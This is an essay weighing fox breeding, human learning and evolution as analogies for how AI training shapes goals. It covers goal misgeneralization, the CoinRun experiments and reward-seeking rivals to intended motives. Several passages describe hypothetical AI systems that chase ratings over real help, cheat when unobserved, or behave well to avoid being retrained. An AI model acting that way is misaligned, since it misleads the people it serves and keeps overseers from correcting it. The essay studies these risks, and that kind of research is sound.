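In 1959, the geneticist Dmitry Belyaev began the best-known experiment in breeding for temperament, an attempt to produce tame foxes in Novosibirsk, Siberia. *Early Canid Domestication* (Trut, 1999) describes its first 40 years. Belyaev started with 30 males and 100 females, most of them from a fur farm in Estonia, and selected only for tameness. When a pup was a month old, an experimenter offered it food by hand while trying to stroke it. The team repeated this test monthly until the pup was six or seven months old, then graded it. Foxes in the lowest class fled or bit, those in the middle class put up with handling, and those in the top class wagged their tails and whined. In the years just before the paper, the team bred only 4 or 5% of the males and about 20% of the females. The foxes got no training and spent most of their lives in cages, with brief human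 contact, so that any tameness would come from their genes.

By the sixth generation, the team had to add a higher class, the "domesticated elite", for foxes that whimpered for attention and licked experimenters' hands. Scientific American's *Wild Foxes Can Be Transformed into Pets in a Few Generations* reports that 2% of the selected foxes were in this class at that point. Trut gives the share as 18% in the tenth generation, 35% in the twentieth, and 70 to 80% after 30 to 35 generations.

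A standard rule from genetics shows why a breeder can make such quick progress without knowing anything about fox brains:

*R* = *h*² · *S*

Here *S* is how far the chosen parents exceed the population's average, *h*² is the share of the variation that offspring inherit, and *R* is the resulting rise in the average. Trut's team swapped newborns and embryos between mothers of different temperaments and estimated that genes explain about 35% of the variation in how foxes react to an experimenter. If tameness follows a bell curve, the tamest 5% of males average 2.06 standard deviations above the mean, and the tamest 20% of females average 1.40. Averaging the two sexes gives an *S* of 1.73, so *R* should be 0.35 × 1.73, or about 0.6 standard deviations per generation. Four generations at that rate would make the average fox as tame as roughly the tamest 1% of the original population. In practice,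 progress slows as selection uses up the inherited variation.

The feedback was very sparse. Half a year of tests on each fox led to a single decision about whether to breed from it. By the formula for a pass-or-fail mark, that decision carries an average of 0.29 bits for a male and 0.72 for a female. At those rates, the 45,000 foxes of the first 40 years supplied at most about 23,000 bits, which a language model can get from around 11,500 tokens of text.

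The selected foxes also changed in ways that no one had tested for. After 12 generations, their resting levels of corticosteroids, a group of stress hormones, were slightly more than half those of a control group. After 28 to 30 generations, the levels had halved again. Ordinary farm pups begin to show fear at six weeks, but the selected pups did so at nine weeks or later, so selection worked partly by giving them longer to learn to be comfortable around people.

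The foxes' friendliness extended somewhat beyond the tests. Researchers who raised a few pups at home found them good-tempered and devoted. Several foxes escaped from the farm for days at a time and all came back, although Trut notes that they probably couldn't have survived in the wild. Belyaev had selected for friendliness to people, and the pups were less friendly to each other. In group tests, they snarled fiercely at one another while competing for the handler's attention.

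### Canadian ancestors

Belyaev started with farm-bred foxes, although popular accounts often have him turning wild animals into pets within ten generations. *The History of Farm Foxes Undermines the Animal Domestication Syndrome* (Lord, Larson and colleagues, 2019) traces his foxes back to Prince Edward Island in Canada, where farmers had kept and bred foxes since the 1880s. Leo Frank, a fur-trade promoter, supplied 65 pairs to start the Russian industry in 1928. A 1922 photograph shows him holding a fox in his arms. Belyaev also favoured unusually calm animals when he chose his founders, so he was strengthening a trait the population already had. *Genotyping-By-Sequencing (GBS) Detects Genetic Structure and Confirms Behavioral QTL* (2015) likewise takes how quickly the foxes changed as strong evidence that the founders already carried the relevant gene variants.

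Breeding from wild animals went less well. Trut's institute also caught 50 river otters, but only eight contributed to the next generation, and the researchers eventually gave up the project.

The main dispute is about side effects. Belyaev believed that selecting for tameness had also produced floppy ears, curled tails and white patches, by altering genes that regulate the body's development. Lord and colleagues collected the available figures:

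| Trait | Selected foxes | Unselected farm foxes | Already present on Prince Edward Island? |
|---|---|---|---|
| White patches | 12% | 1% | Yes |
| Curled tail | 9% | 1% | Unknown |
| Brown mottling | 0.45% | 0.09% | Yes |
| Ears slow to stand up | 0.23% | 0.17% | Yes |

They found no evidence that the tamest animals were the ones with these traits, and the Canadian farmers had bred for white markings on purpose. Both groups of foxes also descend from few ancestors, so chance alone could have made some gene variants much more common in one group than in the other. *Geometric morphometric investigation of craniofacial morphological change in domesticated silver foxes* (2021) supports them with skull measurements from a small sample, in which wild foxes differed more from either farmed group than the farmed groups differed from each other. *The neural crest cell hypothesis* (2021) adds that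 a trait can change along with tameness without sharing a genetic cause with it.

The change in temperament holds up despite all this. Lord and colleagues accept that the selected foxes differ from unselected ones in heritable ways, and other researchers have confirmed the difference outside Novosibirsk. *Welfare of American mink, red and Arctic foxes, raccoon dog and chinchilla* (2025) describes a comparison between the offspring of a line selected for over 30 generations and ordinary Finnish farm foxes. The foxes from the selected line were more willing to eat in front of a person, and had less of the stress hormone cortisol in their blood both before and after handlers caught and restrained them. Crosses between the two groups fell between them on these measures. Each group had only 8 to 19 foxes.

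### What follows if breeding works

The breeders never directly altered a fox's brain, and they got less than a bit of information from each animal, yet the foxes became friendly. An optimizer can therefore produce a disposition that someone has chosen even when it works indirectly and gets sparse feedback. So the lack of a chosen target probably explains a good deal of how human values turned out, and two-level optimization and sparse feedback explain less of it than critics of the evolution argument suppose.

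Like people, the foxes don't pursue genetic fitness. How many offspring a fox left depended mainly on its tameness score, but a fox that licks someone's hand isn't trying to raise its score or have pups. It seems to like the company. The experiment therefore produced the same gap that Yudkowsky finds in humans, between what determined which animals reproduced and what the animals want. This wasn't a problem, because Belyaev wanted friendly foxes, not foxes that wanted to be chosen for breeding. Supporters of the breeding analogy argue that, in the same way, an AI system that doesn't care about its reward is a problem only if its developers wanted it to, and normally they wanted it to be honest or helpful.

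This reasoning weakens the second premise of the evolution argument as a warning, because it changes which gap matters. A developer should worry about the gap between the trait they wanted and the trait they got. Natural selection had no intended trait, so the human case can't be used to measure that gap, but breeding can.

The foxes differ from humans in more than having a breeder. An experimenter can grade a fox's friendliness in a few minutes, whereas fitness takes generations to measure. Friendliness also depends on fear and stress hormones, which a genome can influence without locating any learned concept in the brain. Nobody has tried to breed a fox that cares about its keeper's long-term interests, and on Turner's account of what genomes can reach, that would be far harder. The foxes also lived in the same sort of cages in which the team tested them, and they had no means of inventing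 anything like contraception. So the experiment shows that breeding can instil a simple trait under familiar conditions, but it doesn't test what happens when the products of selection become capable enough to change their own surroundings, as humans did.

Dogs have had longer to adapt to people, and they live in more varied conditions. Supporters of the analogy point out that most breeds hardly ever attack people unprovoked, apart from some that breeders selected for aggression. Even so, a dog's affection might not be a good guide to how an extremely powerful being would treat us. Superintelligent dogs might replace us with owners who were always home and had more time to walk them.

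### Tigers and pugs

In a discussion of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a commenter raised Christiano's argument and asked why the book had no answer to it. A MIRI staff member, stressing that this was a personal view, answered with an analogy to the tiger's colour. Deer and other prey have trouble telling orange from green, so an orange tiger is well hidden from them, though it looks startlingly bright to humans. Selection pushed hard for concealment from prey, and the result "squirted sideways" on the one axis the prey couldn't see. The staff member argued that AI systems will likewise respond to developers' tests only along the axes developers know to test. An odd trait on some other axis may go unnoticed until it matters, as the tiger's colour does when a human hunter comes along.

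The staff member also doubts that breeding has gone well even for dogs. Breeders selected pugs and bulldogs for flat faces, which left the dogs struggling to breathe. Breeders also had the advantage of starting with a known animal whose traits vary within fairly predictable limits. AI developers have no such starting point, and nobody understands in much detail how AI systems work inside.

The pug's case differs slightly from the tiger's. Pugs are known to have trouble breathing, and their flat faces cause it, so a breeder who selected for easier breathing would have to accept a longer muzzle. The two things people want conflict. The tiger's colour is a blind spot, because deer can't see that it is orange. AI developers face both problems, but more thorough testing helps only with blind spots.

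Belyaev attributed the foxes' white patches to selection for tameness, while Lord and colleagues argue that chance and earlier breeding could have produced them. Both explanations fit the argument about blind spots, because in either case a trait that nobody was selecting for became 12 times as common. White patches do no harm, but a change in how foxes treated each other might have been more serious.

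Tameness can have different causes. *Shared reproductive disruption, not neural crest or tameness, explains the domestication syndrome* (2023) collects researchers' descriptions of tameness, including less aggression, less fear of humans, weaker stress reactions generally and a greater tendency to form social bonds. One account adds poorer hearing and eyesight, which would give an animal less to be alarmed by. Any of these might help a fox stay calm while a stranger strokes it. A breeder who wants affection but tests only for calm could therefore end up with a fox that barely notices people. Belyaev's team reduced this risk by adding the elite class, because a fox had to seek people out to qualify.

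### Davis on simple functions and the choice of data

In the same discussion, a MIRI staff member compared tests to a few lines on a page. Countless shapes would fit between the lines, and hardly any of them is the one the developers intended. Zack Davis, whose dialogue presented the objection from sparse rewards, replied that training doesn't arrive at one of these shapes at random. Neural networks are biased toward simple functions, so the number of complicated functions that would also pass the tests is little evidence of which one training will find. The staff member would instead have to explain why the simplest function that fits the data would be a bad one.

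He also thinks gradient descent looks better than breeding in this respect, because developers can specify billions of input–output pairs. Language models have learned to write perfect English, which nobody could breed a dog to speak. But Davis sees a danger that developers may not know which data would lead to the behaviour they want.

The staff member accepted that the bias towards simple functions is real and gives some grounds for hope, but considered it too weak to solve the problem. In the staff member's view, people should assume that developers don't know how to choose the right data until developers make a convincing case that they do. This makes the disagreement much narrower. The staff member and Davis agree that the choice of data is a serious problem and that advanced AI is dangerous. Davis objects to the claim that training would probably go wrong even with well-chosen data,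 simply because so many other functions fit the data.

Selective breeding is an imperfect analogy for AI training. Training provides more feedback, so it can specify a trait as complicated as English, which breeding could never do. But feedback, however dense, is useful only to someone who can recognize the behaviour they want, as the breeders who selected foxes for friendliness could.

### A lifetime as a training run

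Pope thinks the way each person's values form through experience is a better comparison for AI training than natural selection or breeding. One of Pope's reasons is that experience shapes values directly. Another is that brains, like large neural networks, have far more adjustable connections than a genome has parameters.

Pope's other reasons are about the amount and quality of the evidence. The human species evolved only once, but billions of people have grown up, each with somewhat different genes and experiences. Researchers can watch children learn and run experiments, whereas they can only guess at most of the selection pressures of 100,000 years ago. Pope concedes that humans are a tiny sample of all possible minds, but replies that the single case of human evolution is an even narrower sample.

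In weighing the evidence about how a learner's values relate to what it was trained on, he gave about 60% of the weight to human learning and about 4% to human evolution. The remaining 36% went to everything else, including economics, microbial ecology, politics, game theory and machine-learning results. He said he had not considered the estimate very deeply. In a later note, he wrote that he had since learned more about deep learning theory and had moved his weights "quite a lot" towards machine-learning results, but he gave no new figures.

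People share nearly all of their reward circuitry, and almost all of them grow up among other people, so the billions of human lives are not fully independent evidence. They are good evidence about how values change with experience, but poor evidence about what would happen under a very different reward function, such as an AI system's. Pope's later change of mind therefore seems sensible, since researchers can vary the reward in experiments on AI systems but not in children.

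Another argument for the comparison is that brains have been more useful to engineers than evolution has. A commenter in a debate over Soares's ice cream example cited convolutional networks, which were partly inspired by the visual system, and experience replay, in which a program learns again from stored memories, as the hippocampus may do. The commenter knew of no comparable contribution from evolution. Others replied that evolution predicts more general facts, for example that a species or a network can adapt too closely to one environment and do badly elsewhere.

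### People do not simply want reward

Most people's main goal is not to activate their own reward circuitry. It would be if direct and dense training turned the training signal into the learner's goal. Pope imagines a button that would give someone as much reward as their brain can register but would kill a member of their family, and he expects most people to refuse to press it. They came to love the family member partly because time together was rewarding, but they care about the person and not about the reward as such.

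This supports premise 3 of the evolution argument in one respect, because the training signal has not become the learner's goal even though the optimization is as direct and the feedback as dense as the critics could ask for. Neither direct optimization nor dense feedback removes this kind of gap.

Pope nevertheless finds the human case reassuring, because what people value has a lot in common with what they found rewarding. Someone who grew up loving dogs is unlikely to want a future without dogs, and he doubts that giving such a person great power would change that. A developer might prefer a system that valued what it was rewarded for to one that wanted reward itself, since the second would have a reason to interfere with the source of the reward. Similarly, a music teacher who praises a girl for practising hopes that she will come to love the piano rather than the praise, and will still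 play 20 years after her last lesson.

But the teacher could also have produced a girl who plays only when someone is listening. The MIRI staff member uses upbringing as a similar warning. Parents, schools and churches impose rules hoping to teach something deeper, such as empathy or piety, but many children learn to look obedient while developing their own values, which emerge when they leave home.

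Parents can praise and punish a child, but unlike AI developers, they can't alter the learner's reward circuitry. If a boy lies about a broken window and escapes punishment, his relief rewards the lie, even though his parents wouldn't want it to. Bullying and cheating can feel good too. Breeders and developers, by contrast, can choose what to reward. Supporters of the breeding analogy consider this its main advantage over the comparison with human learning. The advantage is smaller if developers can't detect lies either, because they may then reward them.

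### Ev, a designer who leaves

Steven Byrnes combined the two comparisons in a thought experiment. He wrote it for the commenter who had praised the brain analogy and raised the level objection. Byrnes took evolution out because his point didn't need it.

A demigod called Ev lives on the savannah 100,000 years ago and wants to design humans with high genetic fitness. She gives them a powerful learning algorithm and then works out its reward function. Injuries should hurt, so she installs damage sensors and an aversion to pain. Sugary food is valuable, so she puts a sweetness detector on the tongue and makes sweetness rewarding, especially when the person is hungry. She tests her humans on the savannah, adjusts a few settings, and leaves them alone for 100,000 years.

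When Ev returns, some people refuse to walk under ladders and others care a lot about the position of Jupiter. Some take Ozempic because they dislike the appetite she gave them, or Adderall because they dislike their attention span. She made exploration rewarding so that people would get to know their surroundings, but they are exploring imaginary worlds in video games at home. Byrnes grants that Ev could be blamed for not foreseeing some of this, but she could hardly have predicted it in detail. Ev corresponds to AI programmers, a human life to a training run, and her long absence to a future in which AI systems act and invent things without close supervision.

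Unlike natural selection, Ev has a goal, foresight and an understanding of her own design. The surprises still occur, so they can't be due to blind mutation or to the few bits of information that selection supplies per generation. The remaining explanation is that she wrote a reward function for one set of conditions, and the learners then changed those conditions. Byrnes limits the lesson to the kinds of AI he expects, which learn mainly through reinforcement learning. It applies less clearly to a language model that has learned mostly by predicting human text.

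How badly Ev has failed is also debatable, since Cannell would count the size of the human population as a great success. The thought experiment shows that she couldn't have known in advance what humans would come to care about, but it doesn't show that the result had to be a disaster by her standards.

Belyaev's team tested every new generation of foxes and added a new class when the old ones no longer separated the friendliest animals from the rest. Ev chose to test her humans only at the start. If she had come back every few centuries, she would have seen the first sweets and the first contraceptives, and she could have adjusted the reward function while people were still unable to stop her. Christiano's optimism about breeding humans assumes this kind of continued supervision, by people who are friendly, and clever enough to notice what is going wrong. Byrnes expects AI systems to eventually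 act without such supervision.

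## Why a dense signal can still leave the goal open

Belyaev's team could keep breeding foxes for less fear because a frightened fox shows its fear when someone reaches into the cage. The team could not have selected against a motive that never showed, however often it repeated the test. Training likewise responds to what a system does, so if two motives produce the same behaviour throughout training, the feedback favours neither, however much information it contains and however directly it changes the weights. Writers who think that the differences in optimization levels and feedback density weaken the lesson of human evolution, but don't remove it, rely mainly on this point.

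### Same outputs, same loss

Suppose a network with weights *w* gives the output *y* for some training input. By the chain rule,

∂*L*/∂*w* = ∂*L*/∂*y* · ∂*y*/∂*w*

The first factor depends only on the output and the correct answer, so two networks with the same outputs on every training input have the same loss and the same first factor, even if they reach those outputs in different ways. If the outputs are already as good as they can be, the first factor averages to zero and training changes neither network. If they aren't, training may change the two sets of weights differently, because the second factor depends on each network's internal workings. But training is still correcting the same errors in both networks, and neither motive counts as an error.

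*Deep Learning for Physicists* (2026), an introduction to neural networks, states the general rule that the objective a network comes to pursue has to agree with its training loss only on the training data. It compares this to a classifier of cats and dogs for which the rule "white means dog" worked on all the training pictures. When a system stays competent in new conditions but pursues something other than the intended goal, the failure is usually called *goal misgeneralization*.

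Suppose a hardware shop trains an assistant to recommend products, using customers' ratings of each recommendation as the training score. One possible policy, Helper, recommends the product that will make the best repair. Another, Scorer, recommends the product that will get the best score. In every training case, the customer tried the product in the shop's workshop before rating it, so the product that made the best repair always got the best score. If both policies give that product a probability of 0.99, each has a loss of −log₂ 0.99, or about 0.0145 bits, per case. After a million cases, both have the same total loss of about 14,500 bits.

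Then a man comes in for advice on mending a garden chair. A cheap glue will look perfect until the first rain, and a more expensive one will last for years. He will rate the advice on his way out.

| Case | Best repair | Best score | Helper recommends | Scorer recommends |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All training cases | The product that worked in the workshop | The same product | That product | That product |
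| Garden chair, rating at the door | Dearer glue | Cheap glue | Dearer glue | Cheap glue |
| Garden chair, rating after a year | Dearer glue | Dearer glue | Dearer glue | Dearer glue |

Adding the chair to the training data doesn't help Helper. If the shop collects the rating at the door, the cheap glue counts as correct, so Helper loses 6.64 bits on that case and Scorer loses 0.0145. If the shop waits a year for the rating, the more expensive glue counts as correct, but a Scorer that knows about the change recommends it too. In any scored case, either the two policies agree or Scorer gets the better score.

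This makes score-seeking unusually hard for training to rule out, though it requires a system that understands how its trainers compute the score. Developers can also look for it outside training. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, an essay on which motives training strengthens, describes tests in which developers credibly offer an AI high reward for doing something harmful or useless. A system that wants reward accepts, revealing its motive. A system that wants lasting influence would refuse, to avoid giving developers a reason to retrain it, so the test would not distinguish it from one that wants to help.

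### What more varied cases exclude

Most rivals are easier to rule out than Scorer. For example, a policy that aims to please customers at the door does badly once the shop collects ratings after a year. Each new kind of case can rule out rivals like this, and dense feedback makes it practical to include many cases.

Suppose the assistant gives yes-or-no answers and each request has seven yes-or-no features. There are 2⁷ = 128 possible requests and 2¹²⁸ possible policies, and the correct answer to each new request rules out half of the policies that remain. Now suppose that one feature, whether the repair will get wet, was "no" in every training case, while the other six took every combination. The assistant has seen 64 requests, and 2⁶⁴ policies, or about 18 billion billion, still fit. Showing it the same 64 requests another million times would exclude none of these policies, but the correct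 answer to one request about a repair that will get wet would exclude half.

*Alignment via Generalization* (Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua, 2026) builds a theory around the difference between more examples and more kinds of requirement. It considers a car that learns by imitating human drivers. On a wide road, drifting slightly left or right hardly matters, but the loss still rewards predicting exactly what the human did. Suppose model A predicts ordinary driving better than model B, saving 0.001 bits per moment, but has a 50% chance of hitting an obstacle that B would avoid. If such hazards come up once in 100,000 moments, A's one extra bit of loss at each hazard adds only 0.00001 bits per moment on average, so the loss ranks A well ahead of B.

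Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's remedy is to give each requirement its own test and pass mark, so that smoother cruising can't make up for collisions. They also prove how much testing is needed to estimate how much success on the training requirements overstates success on requirements in general. To get within 0.1 on their scale with 95% confidence, a simple version of the method needs about 3,500 new requirements but only ten examples of each. The guarantee covers only the range of requirements the tester draws from. If nobody thinks to include rain, more tests won't cover it. They leave open how to choose requirements that capture what people want.

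Variety also separates a useful trait from one that merely accompanies it. *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies Price's equation to reinforcement learning. In its simplest experiment, a hidden quality of each action determined the reward, and a second trait was correlated with that quality but had no effect on the reward. The trait became more common when the correlation was positive and less common when it was negative, much as the equation predicted. The experiment used GRPO, so a proxy can spread this way without a genome.

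Yudkowsky accepts that training can remove every error that matters if it covers the right cases. In *Alexander and Yudkowsky on AGI Goals* (2023), a conversation with the writer Scott Alexander, he imagines an AI trained to earn achievements in the game Minecraft. If the game stays the same after training and the score covers everything the developers want, any tendency that works against the achievements will show up during training, and gradient descent will remove it. He thinks this might even work for a system with human-level general intelligence, as long as nothing it did in training could harm anyone. But he knows of no task of this kind that would protect the world from other, more dangerous AI systems.

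### Which of the fitting solutions training finds

When many policies fit the data, the training method still produces one of them. The method's tendency to favour some of these policies over others is its *inductive bias*. Davis appealed to this bias when he told the MIRI staff member that neural networks favour simple functions.

Mingard, Rees and colleagues (2023), in *Do deep neural networks have an inbuilt Occam's razor?*, tested the claim with the same seven yes-or-no features. They trained networks on 64 of the 128 inputs until they made no mistakes, then tested them on the other 64. A learner that picked at random among the 2⁶⁴ fitting functions would do no better than chance. The networks did much better when the correct function was simple, because even before training, random weights produce simple functions far more often than complicated ones. The probability of a function *f*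 is at most about

2^(−*a*·*K*(*f*) + *b*)

where *a* and *b* are constants and *K*(*f*) is the function's complexity, which the researchers estimated from how far a compression method can shorten the list of its outputs.

Starting a network with larger random weights weakened this bias. The altered networks still fitted the training data perfectly, but they made many more mistakes on new inputs when the correct function was simple. This is good evidence that the bias matters, since the data and the network's size stayed the same. Even in the altered networks, the simplest functions were about 10²⁵ times as likely as the average one, but that was not enough to offset the number of complex functions, which doubles with each extra bit of complexity. Both kinds of network did badly when the correct function was very complicated.

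Language models have a similar bias, and its strength depends on how developers build and train them. *Can Transformers Really Do It All?* (2026) reviews studies which found that transformers, the design behind current language models, favour simple functions more than the LSTM, an older design, does. *Data Distribution as a Lever for Guiding Optimizers Toward Superior Generalization* (2026) reports that one alternative to ordinary gradient descent has a weaker simplicity bias when used to train transformers.

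The argument from identical losses can't show on its own that AI systems will get the wrong goals, because it applies equally to every skill a network learns. A language model could in principle write perfect English for every prompt in its training data and gibberish for all others, and its training loss would be the same as if it wrote perfect English for every prompt. This doesn't happen, because the general rules of English are simpler than a list of the prompts that need them. The argument is a reason for concern only if some rival motive is about as simple as the intended one, or simpler.

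Simplicity can also trade off against the amount of data. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, treat a network as if it were looking for the shortest complete description of its data. For *N* examples, the cost of a rule is

*C* + *N* · *D*

where *C* is the number of bits needed to describe the rule and *D* is the average number of extra bits per example that its imperfect predictions cost. Say a shortcut takes 200 bits to describe and wastes 0.11 bits per example, while a rule that works everywhere takes 1,000 bits and wastes 0.01. The shortcut is cheaper up to 8,000 examples, and after that the better rule wins. A third rule might take 6,000 bits and waste nothing, because it also uses peculiarities of the particular places the data came from. It becomes the cheapest beyond 500,000 examples, although it may fail anywhere new.

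The researchers tested this on images of handwritten digits to which they had added colours and watermarks linked to the correct answer. Across their settings, the amounts of data at which they predicted networks would switch cues correlated at 0.976 with the amounts they observed. With more data, networks first switched from the simple colour cue to the digit's shape. With still more, they switched from the shape to the watermarks, which predicted the answer better but were useless in new settings. An assistant might similarly learn to recognize each rater's tastes from enough ratings by the same few people. Dense feedback from a narrow set of conditions can thus lead a network away from the robust rule as well as towards it.

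### Is the intended goal the simple one?

*The behavioral selection model* describes three kinds of motive that would each lead a system to earn the highest possible reward. The system might want reward or influence for its own sake. It might have some unrelated long-term goal and behave well to keep the influence it needs. Or it might have a collection of narrow motives, each suited to some of the training tasks. Where the scoring is flawed, a system that wants to help, as developers intended, earns slightly less because it will pass up rewards for unhelpful behaviour.

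The goal the system ends up with then depends partly on inductive bias. In *Fitness-Seekers*, Redwood Research, an AI safety organization, considers reward-seeking plausible because it is a simple goal that requires no extra reasoning about how reward will help achieve something else. Varied training may even encourage it. When a system's narrow motives don't cover a new task but it can still work out what would score well, training strengthens whatever general motive led it to do so. Variety therefore works against collections of narrow motives but doesn't favor any particular general motive. *Physics of RL* regards reward-seeking as the easiest general rule that is good enough, but not as inevitable, and suggests rewarding responses for staying on task as well as for their results.

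The argument for expecting the intended goal rests on what the learner already knows. The length of a description depends on the vocabulary available, and Marty and colleagues point out that pretraining shortens the descriptions of complicated solutions. A language model's pretraining text describes many helpful people. According to Anthropic's *Persona selection model*, the model learns in pretraining to simulate many characters, including the assistant that people talk to. Wanting to help may then take only a short description that points to a familiar kind of character. On this account, what the model learns from an example depends on what the example implies about the character, just as a child who learns to bully learns something different from one who learns to play a bully in a school play.

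The same reading also includes flatterers, students who care only about their marks and employees who work hard only when the manager is watching. If each extra bit of description halves a motive's probability, a motive that takes ten fewer bits to describe is about 1,000 times as likely. But nobody has measured the description length of a motive inside a language model, and experiments on functions of seven features don't provide it. So although the simplicity bias is well established, it doesn't yet favour either side of this dispute.

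More behaviour of the same kind wouldn't settle which motive a model has. *From personas to intentions* proposes that researchers also examine models' internals and run interventions in which competing motives would produce different behaviour. Even when the motive is unknown, some of its effects may be predictable. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (2025) finds that if an AI pursues something statistically related to the intended goal, and the situation is sufficiently constrained, it should be possible in principle to set limits on what the AI will do in new conditions.

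### Yudkowsky's narrow channel

The density objection depends on the assumption that more information brings a learner's motives closer to the target. Yudkowsky argues nearly the opposite in the interview that Pope criticizes in *My Objections to “We’re All Gonna Die with Eliezer Yudkowsky”*. Yudkowsky says that gradient descent will do "a weirder thing" than natural selection did with humans, because selection had a much narrower information bottleneck and so found simpler solutions.

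In the conversation with Alexander, he roughly estimates that only about 7.5 megabytes of the human genome's 750 guide the wiring of the brain.

People who can trade favours do better if they know what others would like. Yudkowsky supposes that our ancestors already predicted one another by running their own brains in a special mode, as if they were the other person. A very small addition to this machinery lets people feel a little of what they imagine someone else feeling, so an onlooker winces when a neighbour drops a rock on his foot. This is a simple way to become good at doing favours, and it also produces real concern for other people.

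Alexander asks whether AI systems might acquire morals as children do. A child punished for stealing could learn either "don't steal" or "don't get caught stealing", and most children develop some genuine aversion to theft. He suggests that a general learning process might explain this, because five-year-olds are so bad at avoiding detection that "never steal" works better for them, and the habit lasts. Yudkowsky replies that children have innate machinery for this, and compares them to an animal that grows thicker fur in cold weather. Such an animal needs more innate machinery than one whose fur is always thick, and exposing a different species to the cold won't produce the same coat. He thinks that raising an AI like a child won't produce a human conscience either.

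Alexander then realizes that he has been confusing evolution with childhood learning. AI training combines the two in a single process. Critics of the evolution argument find this difference reassuring, but Yudkowsky sees it as a reason to expect a less human result.

### Concern for others as a test case

Suppose that helping a neighbour costs a person 1 unit and benefits the neighbour by 3. With probability *p* the neighbour later returns a favour worth 3. Someone who only calculates helps if

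3*p* > 1

Someone who also values the neighbour's benefit half as much as their own helps if

3*p* + 1.5 > 1

In a small band where *p* is 0.8, both people help. With a traveller who is leaving tomorrow, *p* is 0, so the calculator refuses, but the caring person still helps.

By the standard of genetic fitness, the caring person has wasted 1 unit. Concern for the traveller is therefore a small case of value drift, but also one of the things people like best about human nature. An AI developer would want the caring version. But if training includes only cases like the first, rewarding cooperative outputs doesn't distinguish the caring version from the other.

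Humans may have got the caring version because the calculating one was harder to build. Yudkowsky notes that fruit bats' social instincts have no "unless I get caught" exception, and he explains this the same way he explains the lack of a drive to spread one's genes. Humans have the exception only imperfectly, and he thinks this may be why children test what they can get away with. A capable language model can represent whether anyone will find out, and gradient descent can connect behaviour to that representation wherever it forms in the network. On Turner's account, a genome can't do this with a learned concept. Direct optimization can therefore fit behaviour more precisely to the score, including any reward for cheating when nobody is looking.

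But if training never rewards the exception, nothing pushes gradient descent to add it. Always cooperating is a shorter rule than cooperating only when someone is watching, so a simplicity bias would favour it. Much then depends on whether training ever rewards a model for cheating unnoticed. *Alignment by Socialization* (2026) takes a similar view. Its experiments with small networks suggest that the training target and the retention of past experience both affect whether agents adopt the trade-offs of their surroundings, and the paper warns that a badly designed environment can teach bad conduct as effectively as a well-designed one teaches good conduct. It doesn't establish that deployed language models work the same way.

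### Pope's reply about comparing levels

Pope doubts that the narrow channel makes evolution's results simpler in any relevant sense. He has no strong expectation about whether a network trained by simulated evolution would learn simpler functions than one trained by gradient descent, which is already strongly biased towards simplicity. He also thinks comparing selection with gradient descent is probably invalid, because they act on different levels.

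A short genome doesn't imply simple values. An adult's likes and loyalties also reflect decades of experience, which isn't stored in the 7.5 megabytes. Training code, the genome's counterpart in AI, can be short too. Pope's reply refutes the general claim that human motives should be simpler than those of a directly trained network, but it leaves open the narrower claim that limited space in the genome favoured a reusable part such as empathy over a more exact solution to the problem of trading favours.

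The genomic networks of Shuvaev and colleagues give this narrower claim some support. When a network for recognizing digits had to pass through their bottleneck, its internal features came to resemble general-purpose edge detectors. Without the bottleneck, the features looked more like detectors for particular digits. In a larger network trained on photographs, the compressed early layers helped with learning to read house numbers, but the compressed final layers made learning slower than starting from scratch. So a narrow channel can encourage general parts, but not reliably. The researchers used gradient descent for both the inner and the outer process, so the effect came from the bottleneck and not from blind selection. They studied vision, so their results are weak evidence about values such as kindness.

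### Mowshowitz and Pope on where goals come from

Pope argued that people's indifference to genetic fitness is no evidence about AI, because each generation consists of new learners with new data. In *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence* (2023), the AI writer Zvi Mowshowitz replies that if this explanation is right, a system's goals depend heavily on the details of its training data, its training conditions and its capabilities at the time. Developers will keep training more capable systems on new data with new methods, so he asks why anyone should find this comforting.

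Pope found the objection baffling. Programmers choose the data and the learning process, which produce the system's goals, and he couldn't see where else the goals would come from. Both men accept this causal account, and the argument from identical losses is consistent with it. They disagree about how well developers can predict which goals their choices will produce.

They also disagree about how to treat the human case as evidence. Mowshowitz argues that if people had turned out to care mostly about their genetic fitness, that would have been encouraging about AI, so the fact that they don't must be at least a little discouraging. Pope replies that such a world is close to impossible and would contradict nearly all his models of how optimization works. Both points can be right. Suppose that, before learning what people care about, someone gives AI a 50% chance of acquiring the intended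 goals. Finding that people pursue fitness would raise this estimate to 90%, but they think there is only a 1% chance of finding that. Finding that people don't pursue fitness then lowers the estimate from 50% to 49.6%. In this example, the human case is evidence, as Mowshowitz says, but very weak evidence.

To show how the two cases differ, Pope also offers the hypothesis that systems trained by reinforcement simply do what they are trained to do. He thinks this is false but closer to the truth than most of his readers believe. For AI it sounds harmless, but for evolution it predicts that people who grow up in different surroundings will behave very differently. Mowshowitz replies that he more or less believes the hypothesis and doesn't find it harmless at all. The shop's assistant illustrates why they can read it so differently. Helper and Scorer recommend different glues to the man with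 the garden chair, and each is doing what it was trained to do.

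## What experiments show about directly trained models

In the experiments described here, gradient descent changed a network's weights directly, with no genome in between. If a system still pursued something its trainers didn't intend, two-level optimization can't be the reason. Sparse feedback might be the reason in some cases, since the training signals ranged from one reward per game to a correct answer at every token.

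### Running past the coin

CoinRun is a simple video game in which a character starts at the left of a level and has to get past obstacles and enemies to reach a coin. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that earned 10 points for reaching the coin and nothing for anything else. In training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right end of the level, but in the test levels it was in a random place the character could reach. The agents still got through the levels skilfully but often missed the coin and ran on to the end.

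The signal was very sparse. In *CoinRun* (2023), a later version of the experiment, a level lasted at most 1,000 steps and offered at most one reward. Training ran for 200 million steps, so the agent played at least 200,000 levels, and its only feedback in each was whether it had reached the coin.

A denser signal might not have helped. Suppose the designers had also given a small reward for every step that brought the character closer to the coin. Since the coin was always at the right-hand end, nearly all of those steps would also have been steps to the right, so an agent that simply ran right would have earned about as much extra reward as one that pursued the coin.

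Moving the coin did help. When the original researchers put it in a random place in some of the training levels, agents ran past it less often, and the more such levels there were, the better they did. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), which repeated the experiment, found that agents trained with coins anywhere in the last 20% of a level also collected coins in the other 80%. The reward still came only from the coin, so the improvement came from the wider range of cases in which agents received it.

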